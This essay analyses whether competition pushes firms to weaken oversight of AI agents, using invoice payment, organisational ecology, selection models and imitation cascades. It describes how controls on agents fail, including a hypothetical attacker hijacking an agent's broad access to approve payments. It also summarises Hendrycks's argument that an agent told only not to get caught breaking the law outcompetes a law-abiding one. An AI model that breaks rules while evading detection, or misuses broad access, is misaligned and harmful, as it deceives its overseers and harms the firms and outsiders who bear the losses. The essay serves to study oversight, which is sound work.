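# Competitive Pressure, AI Agent Adoption and the Weakening of Oversight Inside Firms

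## What firms delegate to agents, and what oversight consists of

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step work by taking actions in software, such as changing code or paying invoices. Firms now give agents work that employees used to do or approve, and managers often explain the hurry by saying that a firm that waits will lose to competitors that don't. A further argument is that if competition pushes firms to adopt agents, it may also push them to cut back the checks on this work, and the market may never force them to restore those checks.

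That argument is hard to test, partly because people on both sides use "oversight" to mean several different things. Paying a supplier is a good example for distinguishing these meanings, because the checks on payment are older than computers, and auditors have described them in detail.

### An agent that pays invoices

*Streamlining the Payment Process While Maintaining Effective Internal Control* (2000), by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, describes how federal agencies traditionally paid their bills. A clerk compared the order, the supplier's invoice and the receiving report, which recorded what arrived and in what condition. Item, quantity, quality and unit price had to agree. If an office ordered fifty chairs, received forty-eight and was billed for fifty, the clerk reduced the bill to cover forty-eight. A certifying officer then had to make sure the payment was legal and accurate,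 and could be personally liable for it.

Suppose a firm gives this job to an agent. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a system that repeatedly plans a step towards its task, acts with its tools and observes the result. Here the agent reads the invoice, looks up the order, finds the delivery two chairs short, searches the mailbox for a credit note, finds none, corrects the amount, enters the payment and confirms that the bank accepted it. An older accounting program with a fixed matching rule would have stopped at the mismatch and waited for a person. The agent saves labour by continuing on its own, but this also means a mistake can affect more of the steps that follow.

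The language model in an agent only produces output. The software around the model, which Reid and colleagues call the harness, turns that output into actions and can hold an action until a person approves it. The firm therefore largely chooses how much freedom an agent has.

In mid-2026 many firms were still cautious about what they delegated to agents. Reid and colleagues consulted a selection of marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups, and found two common arrangements. Inside the firm, agents wrote code, did research or managed calendars, where a person or an automatic test could check the result. Where agents dealt with outsiders, firms kept them on narrow tasks with strict limits, such as extracting information from submitted documents. Software development has moved fastest. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 count in which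 47% of developers used AI tools daily. An agent that reads invoices fits these arrangements, but one that also pays them goes beyond them and probably beyond official advice. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six cyber security agencies from five countries wrote, recommends agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks.

### What each control catches

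Oversight means people's ability to understand, check, stop and correct what an agent does, and their use of that ability. Chan and colleagues point out that an organisation may have the capacity for oversight but not use it, either to save money or through negligence. For example, a firm has no oversight if its ten trained reviewers never open the files.

Internal controls are the rules and checks that put oversight into practice: access limits, approvals, separation of duties, review, logs and audits. Under GAO's *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), they should give reasonable, not absolute, assurance that an organisation will meet its objectives. A careful firm would put at least six of these controls around the invoice agent.

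| Control | What it catches | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Spending limit | A single large payment that nobody intended | A run of wrong payments, each under the limit |
| Second approver | An invoice that does not fit the order, if the approver compares the two | Anything the approver waves through |
| Separation of duties (the agent that pays cannot add suppliers or change bank details) | Fraud or error that needs one actor to control every step | Two people, or two agents, that fail together |
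| Log | Who did what and when, once somebody asks | Everything, until somebody reads it |
| Sample audit | Errors that recur, including small ones | A rare, large error outside the sample |
| Power to halt | Damage still under way | Payments that have already left |

The first three controls act before the money leaves the firm, and the rest mostly act afterwards. GAO tells managers to consider preventive controls first, and notes that the effectiveness of a later control depends on how quickly somebody corrects the problem. Agents make it harder to correct problems in time, because an agent that misreads a discount clause can repeat the error on every invoice overnight, while a clerk may repeat it only a few times before a colleague notices.

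Separation of duties is also less effective when agents take over both halves of the work. Reid and colleagues cite a test of more than 350 language models in which, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. A second agent is therefore a weaker check than a second person with independent judgement. The threat of dismissal or liability also doesn't deter an agent, so a named employee has to carry the personal liability that kept a certifying officer careful.

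A weakness in one control can disable others. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical case in which a firm puts an agent in charge of procurement approvals and, "to reduce friction", gives it broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. Nobody reviews those permissions after deployment. An attacker breaks into a minor tool the agent uses, inherits the agent's access, and then changes contracts and approves payments without setting off an alert. The log looks normal because every entry carries the identity of a trusted agent.

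### Removed, never installed, dormant or replaced

If a third of firms reported in a survey that their agents pay invoices without a second approver, that figure alone would not show that oversight had weakened. Some of these firms may have removed the second approver, while others may have set up the process last year without one. The figure would also miss firms whose policy requires a second approver but whose approver accepts every payment within four seconds.

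GAO's *Deficiencies in Design, Implementation, or Operating Effectiveness* treats a missing control as a deficiency in design, a sound control not put in place correctly as a deficiency in implementation, and a control that does not work as designed as a deficiency in operation. The four-second approver is a deficiency in operation, and the North Carolina Department of State Treasurer gives nearly the same example, the failure of dual authorisation for significant disbursements. These categories describe a control's state during an audit, not how it got that way, so a control that a firm removed and one it never installed both count as missing. Telling them apart requires records from before the firm adopted the agent, and only a removed control is direct evidence that the firm reduced its checking.

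Dormant controls are the hardest to see from outside. They often result from habituation, in which reviewers gradually check less carefully after many uneventful approvals. One remedy Reid and colleagues list is to plant known errors in the queue and count how many the reviewers catch. Without a test like this, a firm can truthfully report that a person approves every payment and still know very little about how well anyone checks them.

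Erosion of oversight means that an agent's work gets less checking relative to the harm it could do. Chan and colleagues have a related measure, the "oversight gap", which is the oversight a process needs minus the oversight it gets. Either quantity can change. For example, an approver who can properly examine 100 invoices a day sees all of an agent's work while the agent handles 100 a day. If the volume grows to 1,000, 900 go through unexamined, and if the firm has meanwhile set the spending limit at $20,000 per invoice, up to $18 million a day can leave without a human check. Oversight has eroded even though the approver is working as hard as before and the firm has not abolished any checks.

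A firm can also stop requiring human approval of every step without losing protection, because another control now works as well or better. Payment offices made this kind of change long before AI. According to GAO, federal agencies began in the 1960s to examine random samples of small invoices instead of every one. In the 1980s they made wider use of "fast pay", under which an office pays a trusted supplier first and verifies the delivery later. Certifying officers could no longer look at each invoice, and they shifted their attention from individual transactions to the systems that processed them.

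GAO acknowledged that sampling raises the risk of undetected overpayments. It allowed sampling only if the cost of examining the sample, plus the expected losses from errors in the unexamined invoices, was less than the cost of examining every invoice. GAO also foresaw that software would match every receipt against its order and invoice before payment. People would then approve less, and auditors would draw samples only to test the system.

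GAO did not approve every proposal. One agency wanted to combine fast pay with sampling, but its inspector general had found incorrect or missing support for 10% of fast-pay invoices over five months. GAO advised against sampling if the agency's managers and inspector general considered that rate too high. In 2003 GAO rejected a request from the Defense Department's payments office to sample invoices above the usual $2,500 ceiling. The office expected to save about $4.2 million a year, but it had not justified that estimate or its claim that the government's money would be protected.

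The same test shows whether a firm that uses agents has replaced its oversight or eroded it. A firm that stops approving each payment should be able to show its error rate before and after the change, and who would notice if the rate rose. GAO's comparison counts only the payer's own losses, though. This limit matters more for private firms, which may leave out harm to their suppliers or customers if they make the same comparison.

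### Four claims and what would refute them

The argument that competition erodes oversight joins four claims, any of which could be false while the others hold.

The first claim is that firms adopt agents sooner because their competitors have done so or soon will. Fast adoption alone does not show this, since a monopolist would also want an agent that halves the cost of processing an invoice. If firms with few rivals, or public bodies with none, adopted agents for the same kind of work as quickly as firms in crowded markets, that would be evidence against the claim.

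The second claim is that firms imitate each other and so adopt agents more widely than known returns justify. In the extreme case, called an adoption cascade, each firm follows earlier adopters and disregards its own information. For example, a finance director whose own trial went badly might still sign the contract because four competitors have signed. The claim would look wrong if late adopters mostly acted on their own results, earned about as much from agents as early adopters did, and dropped agents that weren't worth their cost.

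The third claim is that competitive pressure weakens firms' controls on agents. Finding weak controls in competitive industries is not enough to show this, because controls can be weak for other reasons. Managers may not understand the risk, or the tools they need may not exist; the Australian Signals Directorate notes gaps in security tooling for agents and immature standards. The claim would be weakened if, for the same potential harm, firms under heavy competitive pressure checked their agents as closely as firms facing little competition. Controls that tightened as competition grew, perhaps because customers demanded it, would be even stronger evidence against the claim.

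The last claim is that the market does not punish weak controls enough to reverse the trend. A careless firm can lose money, customers or its insurance cover. The claim would be false if such losses regularly came soon enough and were large enough to make firms restore their checks. It would also be false if careless firms steadily lost ground to careful ones. Economists call this selection, where the mix of firms changes because some kinds grow or survive more than others, even if no firm changes its practices. One company restoring its checks after an embarrassing incident would be much weaker evidence against the claim, unless its competitors did the same.

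The full argument needs all four claims. If rivalry does not speed adoption, agents are spreading on their merits and competition is not to blame. If imitation does not carry adoption too far, firms are using agents where they are worth using, and may knowingly accept some weaker checks in exchange for a known return. If pressure does not weaken controls, firms may waste money on agents while still overseeing them well. If the market does correct weak controls, the problem is damaging but temporary. A figure for how many firms use agents is relevant only to the first claim, and it cannot settle that claim because it does not separate the effect of rivals from that of falling prices.

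### Where the evidence comes from

No single kind of evidence covers all four claims. Economic models can show what follows from their assumptions, but not whether real firms meet them. Experiments can isolate a cause, though participants usually have much less at stake than a company does. Company records show which firms adopted agents and what they earned, but are open to survivorship bias because firms that failed may be missing. Other industries that competed while reducing checks provide decades of outcomes, although the analogy is imperfect. Surveys reach many sectors and depend on what respondents know and will admit about their employers. Incident reports can reveal which control failed and who bore the losses, but many failures never become public.

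Records of actual reviews are the most direct evidence of oversight. Software projects keep good records because changes are usually submitted as pull requests, which a person can review before they are merged, and the project's history shows who approved each one and when. Chan and colleagues propose that AI companies also record the rate of defects in AI-generated work, sorted by how much review each piece received, and list the actions that agents may take without approval. A payments department could keep the same records. Comparing them over several years, across firms facing different degrees of competition, would provide strong evidence on whether pressure weakens controls. However, companies have a reason to keep defect rates private, since the figures could show outsiders that their controls have weakened.

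## Theory: does selection among firms favour weak controls?

Selection could weaken an industry's controls without any manager relaxing them, if firms that check their agents lightly grow faster than firms that check them closely. Economists have long reasoned about markets this way. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization*, an introduction to a journal issue on the subject, points to a 1950 paper by Alchian that dropped the strict assumption that firms choose the strategy that best serves their performance. A practice can become more common even if managers adopted it by luck or for bad reasons, as long as the firms that have it do well.

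It is less clear that selection favours weak controls on agents. According to the most developed theory of selection among organisations, selection favours reliable ones, which counts against the argument that competition erodes oversight.

### Change by replacement

That theory is organisational ecology, which studies the births, deaths and changes of form in populations of organisations, much as biologists study animal populations. Singh and Lumsden (1990), in *Theory and Research in Organizational Ecology*, credit an influential 1977 article by the sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman with making the case for selection. Most writers on management had assumed that firms adapt, with managers noticing threats and reshaping the firm in response. Hannan and Freeman thought inertia tightly limited this, because a firm has money sunk in equipment and specialised staff, its managers see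 only part of what goes on, and departments that would lose from a reorganisation fight it. If inertia is strong enough, an industry changes mainly because firms of one kind close and firms of another kind open.

On this view, a bank with three layers of payment approval would keep all three and lose customers to a newer firm that started with fewer. An auditor could search the whole industry and find no firm that had removed a control.

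The mathematics comes from population biology. A group of N firms grows more slowly as it approaches K, the number its market can support, and a rival group of M firms uses up some of the same room:

yearly growth of the group = r × N × (K − N − aM) / K

Here r is a group's growth rate in an empty market, and a is the room one rival takes up compared with one of the group's own firms. When two groups want exactly the same customers, a equals 1 for both, and they cannot coexist stably. The group with the larger K survives, even if the other has the higher r. Fast early growth by lightly controlled firms is therefore weak evidence about who wins in a crowded market. The winner depends on K, the number of firms each way of working can support, which reflects both the cost of handling an invoice and how many customers and insurers will accept the firm's controls.

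The number of firms of a given kind also affects how quickly new ones appear. Hannan proposed in 1986 that the first few firms establish the legitimacy of their kind, so that others enter more readily and fewer fail. Later arrivals mostly add competition, which slows entry and raises the failure rate. Singh and Lumsden see strong evidence that foundings follow this pattern. Part of that evidence is Hannan and Freeman (1987), where *The Ecology of Organizational Founding* examines the founding of American labour unions from 1836 to 1985. Failures follow the pattern less consistently. Among telephone companies, for instance, greater numbers brought only competition, even early on.

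In this model, legitimacy comes from the number of firms, regardless of how well they are run. Fifty startups that let agents pay suppliers unsupervised could make the practice look normal before a rare failure has had time to happen. The model also gives every organisation the same weight, which Singh and Lumsden consider a weakness. One large bank doing the same might do more to legitimise the practice than all fifty startups.

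### Why selection may favour controls

Hannan and Freeman argued in a 1984 paper, as Singh and Lumsden summarise it, that selection in modern societies favours organisations that are reliable and accountable, meaning that they deliver much the same quality each time and can show how they did it. An organisation can only do this if it reproduces its structure from day to day. The better it does so, the harder its structure is to change, so inertia is a by-product of the consistency that helps firms survive.

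In Kelly and Amburgey's (1991) account, formal goals and standard routines make a structure reproducible, a reproducible structure becomes inert, and an inert organisation attempts fewer changes to its core. Attempting such changes raises the risk of failure.

Internal controls are much of what makes a firm reliable and accountable in the 1984 paper's sense. A payments office that matches every invoice to its order makes fewer errors, and one that logs each approval can explain the errors it does make. If customers, banks and courts prefer to deal with such an office, a competitor that removes these checks should be more likely to fail, which is the opposite of what the third and fourth claims require.

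However, a firm can demonstrate accountability without careful oversight. In Kelly and Amburgey's medical example, a care provider must be able to show that its doctors followed accepted forms of treatment. A firm could pass a similar test with a complete log of approvals that each took four seconds. Selection for accountability would then preserve the approval step but not the quality of the checking, because outsiders see the record and rarely see how carefully anyone reviewed the work.

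Hannan, Pòlos and Carroll (2004), in *The evolution of inertia*, later made the argument about inertia more exact by proving, within a formal model, that the median level of inertia in a closed population rises over time. *Structural Inertia and Organizational Change Revisited III* adds that selection favours inertia more strongly when organisations have less foresight about the consequences of a change. This seems to fit AI agents, since a firm that gives an agent authority over payments has little experience from which to predict the result. But the theorem assumes a closed population, which excludes new entrants, and startups built around agents are the competitors that established firms say they fear.

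The theory separates changes to an organisation's core from other changes. The core consists of its stated goals, forms of authority, core technology and marketing strategy. An agent that drafts replies to suppliers changes none of these, while one that approves payments changes who has authority. Hannan, Polos and Carroll (2002), in *Structural Inertia and Organizational Change Revisited I*, explain that a core change is dangerous because the first alteration forces others, and reorganising takes time that the firm could have used for something else. The risk of failure grows with the importance of the change and the length of the reorganisation. The theory predicts that this added risk ends if the firm survives the reorganisation.

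The evidence on how readily organisations change is mixed. In a study of voluntary social service organisations by Singh and colleagues, every feature at first seemed to change more often with age. Once the researchers accounted for the time since the last change, older organisations changed their core features less often and their peripheral ones more often. US airlines also made fewer core changes as they aged, but semiconductor companies moved further from their original strategies, and day-care centres followed neither pattern. Inertia is a tendency with many exceptions, so it would be rash to assume that established firms cannot change their controls.

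Inertia can also protect weak controls. Singh and Lumsden describe evidence that conditions at an organisation's founding continue to affect its chances of survival, possibly because it keeps features it acquired at the start. A company founded on unsupervised agents would have to change its forms of authority to add human approval later, and would then face the same hazards as an old bank removing human approval. New organisations also fail more often than established ones in most populations, so many such companies may close for reasons unrelated to their agents.

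Competition can also change what firms are good at. Barnett, in *The Red Queen among Organizations*, describes a race in which weaker competitors fail or learn, and the survivors become stronger, which forces the rest to improve again. Failure rates among Illinois banks fit this account. Recent experience of competition helped a bank survive, but lessons from the distant past could harm it.

Dropping an approval step could start such a race. One firm saves money and cuts its price, and its rivals then drop the step too. The first firm loses its price advantage, and all of them keep the added risk. Barnett also finds that survivors are stronger only in the markets where they succeeded, although their managers may expect the experience to apply elsewhere. A firm that has automated invoice matching for years may be confident about automating payments too, even though a mistaken payment is much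 harder to reverse than a mistaken match.

### The argument that delegating firms win

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, makes the opposing case with a story that he calls speculative and far from certain. In it, agents get cheaper and more capable, and companies need them to stay competitive. People check the agents' work carefully at first, but after months or years without a correction, companies remove the checks "in the name of efficiency". They then set vaguer tasks and give agents access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Companies that resist these changes lose to competitors that adopt them.

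In Hendrycks's argument, the competitive advantage of delegating work to agents depends on their being highly skilled at it. That is now a reasonable assumption for a growing range of tasks, but an advantage from delegation does not imply an advantage from weak controls. A firm can give an agent all of its invoice matching and still keep a spending limit that software enforces at almost no cost. Competition for speed mainly threatens checks that take up people's time, such as an approver's examination of each invoice.

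It is plausible that managers remove checks after a period without corrections, but doing so reflects poor reasoning about risk. From a year without a correction, a firm can learn a good deal about errors that happen weekly, but very little about one that happens every thirty years.

Hendrycks also argues that an agent told not to get caught breaking the law will generally outperform one told never to break it, because the first agent has more options. Extra options help only if the agent judges well when to use them and other people do not react. For example, a supplier that has learned to distrust a firm's agent may ask for payment in advance. The argument is stronger where victims cannot react and the firm's priced liability, the part of the cost of a failure that falls on the firm itself, is small.

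In Hendrycks's account, selection acts quickly partly because he counts generations instead of years, and developers can copy and modify an AI system many times in an hour. Firms have no comparable generations. A company may replace its agent overnight, but customers leave, lawsuits conclude and companies go bankrupt over months or years. If selection among firms works through these events, copying software faster does little to speed it up.

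*Adopt or Be Undercut* (Ziekenoppasser-Powell, 2026) applies a similar argument to listed firms and public bodies. It argues that directors have a duty to deliver economic efficiency. Once other firms cut costs with AI, their lower costs become the benchmark, and a board that has not adopted AI finds its position harder to defend. Adoption becomes the minimum that directors owe, and competition gradually enforces it. Ziekenoppasser-Powell expects firms that do without AI to exit, firms that use it to augment existing work to fall into a trap, and "AI-native" firms to prevail under specified conditions.

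A duty to be efficient gives a clearer reason for adoption than a general fear of rivals, and it supports the first claim. It supports the third less well, because it does not determine how much checking is efficient. A director who counts expected losses could keep an expensive control and still meet the duty. The supporting cases are illustrations from courts, content distribution and knowledge services, and do not compare the survival of otherwise similar organisations. The UK courts do not fit a theory of competitive selection well, since no rival can put them out of business.

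### A small advantage and a rare disaster

An example with invented numbers can show how strong selection would have to be. Suppose weakly controlled and well-controlled firms each make up half of an industry. A weakly controlled firm grows 10% a year but has a 2% chance each year of a failure that ruins it. A well-controlled firm spends more on checking, so it grows 7% a year and has a 0.5% annual chance of ruin. Ruined firms disappear, and no firm changes its controls.

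On average the weak group grows by a factor of 1.10 × 0.98 = 1.078 a year, or 7.8%. The careful group grows by 1.07 × 0.995 = 1.065, or 6.5%. Selection therefore favours weak controls, but slowly. After ten years the weak group's share has risen from 50% to about 53%, and it would take 88 years to reach 75%.

The result depends heavily on the chance of ruin, which is the number a firm is least likely to know.

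| Weak firms' yearly chance of ruin | Weak group's expected growth | Its share after ten years | Chance that a given weak firm has five years without ruin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7.8% | 53% | 90% |
| 3.2% | 6.5% | 50% | 85% |
| 4% | 5.6% | 48% | 82% |
| 6% | 3.4% | 43% | 73% |

Weak controls stop being an advantage once a firm's annual chance of ruin passes about 3.2%. But even at 4%, firms with weak controls, as a group, lose only two percentage points of market share in ten years. Selection can eliminate a bad practice as slowly as it spreads a good one, and roughly four in five firms with weak controls will go five years without a disaster.

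The cost of checking matters as much. In the example, good controls reduce growth by three percentage points a year. If they reduced it by less than about 1.7 points, the careful group would grow faster even when firms with weak controls have only a 2% chance of ruin. Selection could therefore favour a firm that finds a cheaper way to check its agents, without anyone being persuaded that the risk is higher than they thought.

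Looking only at surviving firms exaggerates the growth advantage of weak controls. Surviving firms with weak controls grow 10% a year and surviving careful firms grow 7%, a gap of three percentage points, but the gap is 1.3 points when ruined firms are included. After ten years, a surviving firm with weak controls would be about 32% larger than a surviving careful firm that started at the same size, so its managers could sincerely recommend their methods to others.

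### When weak firms share a model

The calculation so far assumes that firms fail independently. Among 1,000 weak firms, about 20 would fail in the first year, compared with about five among 1,000 careful firms. Insurers, lenders and competitors could notice a difference that large. They could also begin to estimate the risk, because a few years of records would usually be enough to tell 20 failures a year from the 32 or so expected at the break-even rate of 3.2%.

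If all the weak firms run the same model, and it has a flaw that their controls would not stop, each firm's chance of ruin is still 2% a year, but they would all fail together. The chance that none fails is 90% over five years and 82% over ten.

During those quiet years the weak group grows by the full 10%. If ten of them pass, its share reaches 58%, compared with 53% when failures are independent. Its growth still averages 7.8% a year over all possible histories. In about four out of five of those histories, the weak firms take customers throughout the decade from careful competitors, who cannot point to one failure that their extra spending would have prevented. In the rest, the weak group is gone by the end of the decade.

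A thousand firms that can only fail together also provide hardly more evidence about their shared flaw than one firm would. An observer would need about 92 years without a collapse to rule out a yearly risk of 3.2% with 95% confidence. A market could therefore reward weak controls for decades before anyone knew whether they were worth the risk. A collapse would eliminate the weak firms at once and leave the market to the careful firms that had lasted that long. By then, the weak firms' customers and suppliers would have suffered the losses.

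Failures at real firms would not be this closely linked. Two companies that use the same model may set different spending limits, and one of them may halt its agent in time. Smaller incidents would also give some warning if firms reported them. But partly linked failures still have the same effect in a milder form. Buying from different suppliers would probably not remove the link entirely, since different language models often make the same mistakes.

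### Why rapid change needs imitation

Selection in the example is slow because it works only through differences in growth and survival. Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, uses the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology, to separate the levels at which selection acts. The equation's simple form has one term for competition between groups and one for competition within them. Each term is a covariance, which measures how much a trait and growth vary together.

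If the groups are firms and the trait is weak control, the covariance in the first term is 0.25 × 0.0134. The 0.25 comes from the even split between the two kinds of firm, and 0.0134 is the difference in their yearly growth. Dividing by average growth of 1.071 gives 0.0031, so the weak-control firms' share rises by about 0.3 percentage points in the first year. The second term is zero because nothing changes inside any firm.

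Departments within a firm also compete with one another, and this competition can be much faster than competition among firms. A manager may give more work to the team whose agent closes the most tickets, then copy its settings across the company in an afternoon. Harré notes that competition within groups may favour selfish strategies, while competition between groups often favours cooperative ones. So a department could gain budget by skipping checks even though the firm would be safer with them. Whether that happens depends on what the firm measures and rewards.

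Firms also copy one another. Suppose 5% of the careful firms switch to weak controls each year because they saw competitors do so. In the first year, this would move 2.5% of the industry, about eight times as much as selection does. Over ten years, copying alone would raise the weak group's share from 50% to 70%. A single wave of copying could change the industry as much in two years as selection would in decades.

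Copying is compatible with an evolutionary account. Dollimore argues, against critics, that populations of organisations can evolve in a Darwinian way if the theory specifies how traits pass from one organisation to another. Knowledge that moves between firms then becomes part of the evolutionary process, and adaptation and selection are no longer alternatives. Hendrycks's story also involves copying, with corporations that have less capable designs copying more capable ones.

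Selection should therefore cause a slow drift towards weak controls where checking slows growth a lot, ruin is rare and much of the harm falls on outsiders. The drift should be towards stronger controls where checking slows growth little or customers insist on accountability. With the growth differences used here, either drift would move a few percentage points of market share in a decade. If many firms loosen their controls within two or three years, most of them must have changed their own practices, most likely because they were watching each other.

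## Theory: imitation and adoption cascades

Copying a competitor is often sensible. A firm that has tried an agent on its own invoices for a month knows a little about whether agents are worth having, and a competitor that has just bought one presumably knew something too. Two papers from 1992 showed that when firms decide this way in turn, most of their combined knowledge can go unused.

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) introduced the term "informational cascade" for a situation in which a firm that has seen what others chose does best to choose the same, whatever its own information suggests. The decision-makers in the model are rational and don't value conformity for its own sake.

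### How a cascade starts

Firms decide in a fixed order whether to adopt. Adoption costs 1/2 and brings in either 1 or 0. This amount is the same for every firm, and the two values are equally likely at the outset. Each firm has a private signal, such as the result of its own trial, that is right with probability p. It also sees what every earlier firm decided, but not the signals behind those decisions. If adopting and not adopting look equally good to a firm, it tosses a coin.

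Suppose p is 60% and agents are not worth their cost. The first firm has only its own trial to rely on, so there is a 40% chance that the trial misleads it and it adopts. If it does, the second firm can infer that the first trial went well. The second firm then adopts if its own trial also went well. If its own trial went badly, the two results cancel out and it tosses the coin. The chance that it adopts after the first firm does is therefore 40% plus half of 60%, or 70%, and the chance that both adopt is 0.4 × 0.7 = 28%.

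By the same reasoning, both firms correctly reject agents 48% of the time. In the remaining 24% of cases they disagree, so the third firm learns nothing from them and is in the same position as the first.

If the first two firms have both adopted, a third firm whose own trial went badly has to weigh that trial against their decisions. Two adoptions in a row happen 48% of the time if agents are worth having and 28% of the time if they aren't. A bad trial happens 40% of the time if they are worth having and 60% if they aren't. Multiplying gives 0.192 against 0.168, so the chance that agents are worth having is about 53%, and the third firm adopts despite its bad trial. Because it would also have adopted after a good trial, later firms can't learn from its decision how its trial went. The fourth firm and every firm after it are therefore in the same position as the third.

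By the second firm, a cascade has begun in 76% of cases (48% on the right choice and 28% on the wrong one). After ten firms, the chance that no cascade has started is below 0.1%. About 37% of cascades (28/76) end in the wrong choice, so the firms end up right 63% of the time, hardly better than the 60% one firm would manage alone. If 101 firms had instead pooled their trials and gone with the majority, they would have been right about 98% of the time.

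Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, reached a similar result independently and illustrated it with two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. Of 100 diners, 99 have private information favouring B, but the one whose information favours A chooses first, and general opinion leans slightly towards A. The second diner's information cancels out the first diner's, so the second diner goes with general opinion and chooses A. Everyone else follows. If the second diner had acted on their own information, all the later diners would have gone to B. Banerjee calls this harm to later diners the "herd externality". It can be large enough that people who did not yet know their place in the queue would all agree to stop the first few from seeing one another's choices.

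The problem is worse when a respected firm adopts first. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that if the best-informed firm moves first, every later firm copies it, so a whole industry acts on one company's trial. A large bank known for its technology could have this effect on smaller banks.

The basic model is limited in what it can explain about agents because it gives firms a yes-or-no choice, while a real firm can start with 5% of its invoices and expand. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite a 1991 result by Lee that behaviour generally converges on the correct choice when people can choose from a continuous range, because finer choices reveal more of what each person knows. But competitors can learn from these finer choices only if they can see how far a firm has gone, and a press release about a new agent seldom gives the percentage.

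The model is also symmetrical. When agents are worth having, there is the same 28% chance that the first two firms wrongly reject them, in which case every later firm does too. Cascades alone are therefore no reason to expect too much adoption rather than too little.

### Why a cascade breaks easily

After a hundred adoptions, a firm whose trial went badly still puts the chance that agents are worth having at only 53%, because the last 98 decisions added no information. Suppose an auditor then publishes an unfavourable report, and everyone knows that such reports are right 58% of the time. The report is weaker evidence than a single firm's trial, but it lowers the firm's estimate to about 45%, so the firm rejects agents, while a firm whose trial went well still adopts them.

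Firms' decisions now depend on their trials again, so later firms can learn from those decisions. If the next firm adopts, the adoption cascade resumes. If the next two reject, a rejection cascade begins. With these numbers, any unfavourable report that is right more than about 53% of the time is enough to break the adoption cascade.

Repeated public signals make a correct cascade more likely. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated the chance that one is under way by the thousandth decision when private signals are right 75% of the time. The chance is 81% with no public signals, 86% with an average of one per thousand decisions, and 98% with an average of ten.

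They also describe a possible real case, among 84 growers in a New Mexico village. A new hybrid corn yielded three times as much as the old seed, and the share of growers planting it rose from zero in 1945 to 60% in 1947. By 1949 it had fallen to 3%, because the villagers thought the corn tasted worse. The higher yield was obvious from the first harvest, but the drawback took longer to affect what growers planted.

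If a cascade is driving agent adoption, one credible study showing poor returns should make many undecided firms hold back. Firms that have already adopted may respond less, since a company that has dismissed its invoice clerks can't cheaply reverse the decision.

### Other reasons to copy

Firms also copy one another to gain legitimacy, which has little to do with inferring what others know. DiMaggio and Powell (2000), in *The iron cage revisited*, a reprint of a 1983 article, argue that organisations in the same field grow more alike even as each tries to change, a tendency they call isomorphism. It is coercive when a regulator or large customer demands a practice, mimetic when an organisation unsure what to do models itself on another, and normative when members of a profession carry shared training and standards from one employer to the next. They argue that the state and the professions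 have replaced the competitive market as the main force behind this tendency.

Fear of falling behind is different. A firm may think an agent will probably lose money and still adopt it, because if the agent succeeds and only competitors have it, the firm's results will drop well below average. Abrahamson and Rosenkopf built both motives into a 1993 model of bandwagons, which Rosenkopf and Abrahamson (1999), in *Modeling Reputational and Informational Influences in Threshold Models of Bandwagon Innovation Diffusion*, restate and extend. In its basic form:

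B = I + A × n

Here, I is the firm's own estimate of the profit, n is the number of firms that have adopted, and A measures how ambiguous the returns are. The firm adopts if B is above zero.

Suppose five firms expect, in order, a gain of $10,000 and losses of $10,000, $30,000, $50,000 and $150,000 from adopting, and each adoption adds $20,000 of pressure on the remaining firms. The first firm adopts because it expects a gain. The second then adopts because the $20,000 of pressure exceeds its expected loss. The pressure rises to $40,000 and the third firm adopts, then to $60,000 and the fourth adopts. The fifth does not adopt, because its expected loss exceeds the $80,000 of pressure. Four firms have adopted, though three of them expected a loss. If the second firm had expected to lose $25,000 instead of $10,000, only the first would have adopted.

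Rosenkopf and Abrahamson simulated groups of 20 organisations whose estimates of the return from adoption averaged out at a loss. When the estimates were close together, hardly anyone expected a profit, so nobody went first. A slightly wider range of estimates could set off a large bandwagon, and bandwagons spread furthest when the early adopters had high reputations. Bandwagons occurred even when organisations learned, after a delay, that earlier adopters had lost money, partly because organisations in the model give such results less weight when returns are more ambiguous. Firms that find it hard to measure what an AI agent saves would be more exposed to this pressure.

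Success stories can lead firms to copy a practice even when few others have adopted it. *In search of excellence* (Strang and Macy, 2001) models firms that imitate successful ones when they see themselves as failing. *Coevolution in Management Fashion* (Strang, David and Akhlaghpour) later added consultants to this kind of model. Like their clients, these consultants copy whichever of their peers is doing best, rather than engineering fashions through clever rhetoric.

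The four reasons lead to different predictions about agents.

| Reason to copy | Whom a firm copies | What would distinguish it |
|---|---|---|
| Inference from others' choices | Firms it considers well informed, competitors or not | A little credible bad news stops the spread, however many have adopted |
| Legitimacy | Organisations that its customers, investors or regulators respect | Bodies without competitors copy too, and announcing an agent may be enough |
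| Fear of falling behind | Direct competitors | Firms adopt while expecting a loss, and copying fades where competitors are few |
| Success stories | The top performers, even if there are only one or two | Firms copy after poor results, and move on if the agent disappoints |

A trend's response to bad news is especially useful for telling whether it is a cascade. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that conformity based on sanctions, shared benefits or a taste for conforming gets sturdier as more people join, while a cascade stays as fragile as it was at the start. An industry that kept adopting agents despite several credible reports of poor returns would probably not be in a cascade.

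Fear of falling behind is the only reason for imitation that requires competitors. City councils, for example, could adopt agents beyond what known returns justify because each assumes the others have looked into it. Evidence of excessive imitation would therefore support the second claim, but would not show that competition caused the imitation.

Imitation is not always wasteful. Park and Puranam, in *Vicarious Learning Without Knowledge Differentials*, use computer simulations to show that copying can help a firm even when the firm it copies knows no more than it does, because copying corrects some weaknesses of learning only from one's own experience. For example, a firm that gave up on agents after one unlucky trial might benefit from following a competitor that kept using them.

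### What survivors make a practice look like

Imitation could lead to too much adoption because firms are less likely to see failures than successes. Denrell (2003), in *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management*, argues that managers learn from a skewed sample, because failed organisations have disappeared and books and the business press concentrate on successful ones. This survivorship bias can make a risky practice appear to improve performance even if it has no effect on average performance.

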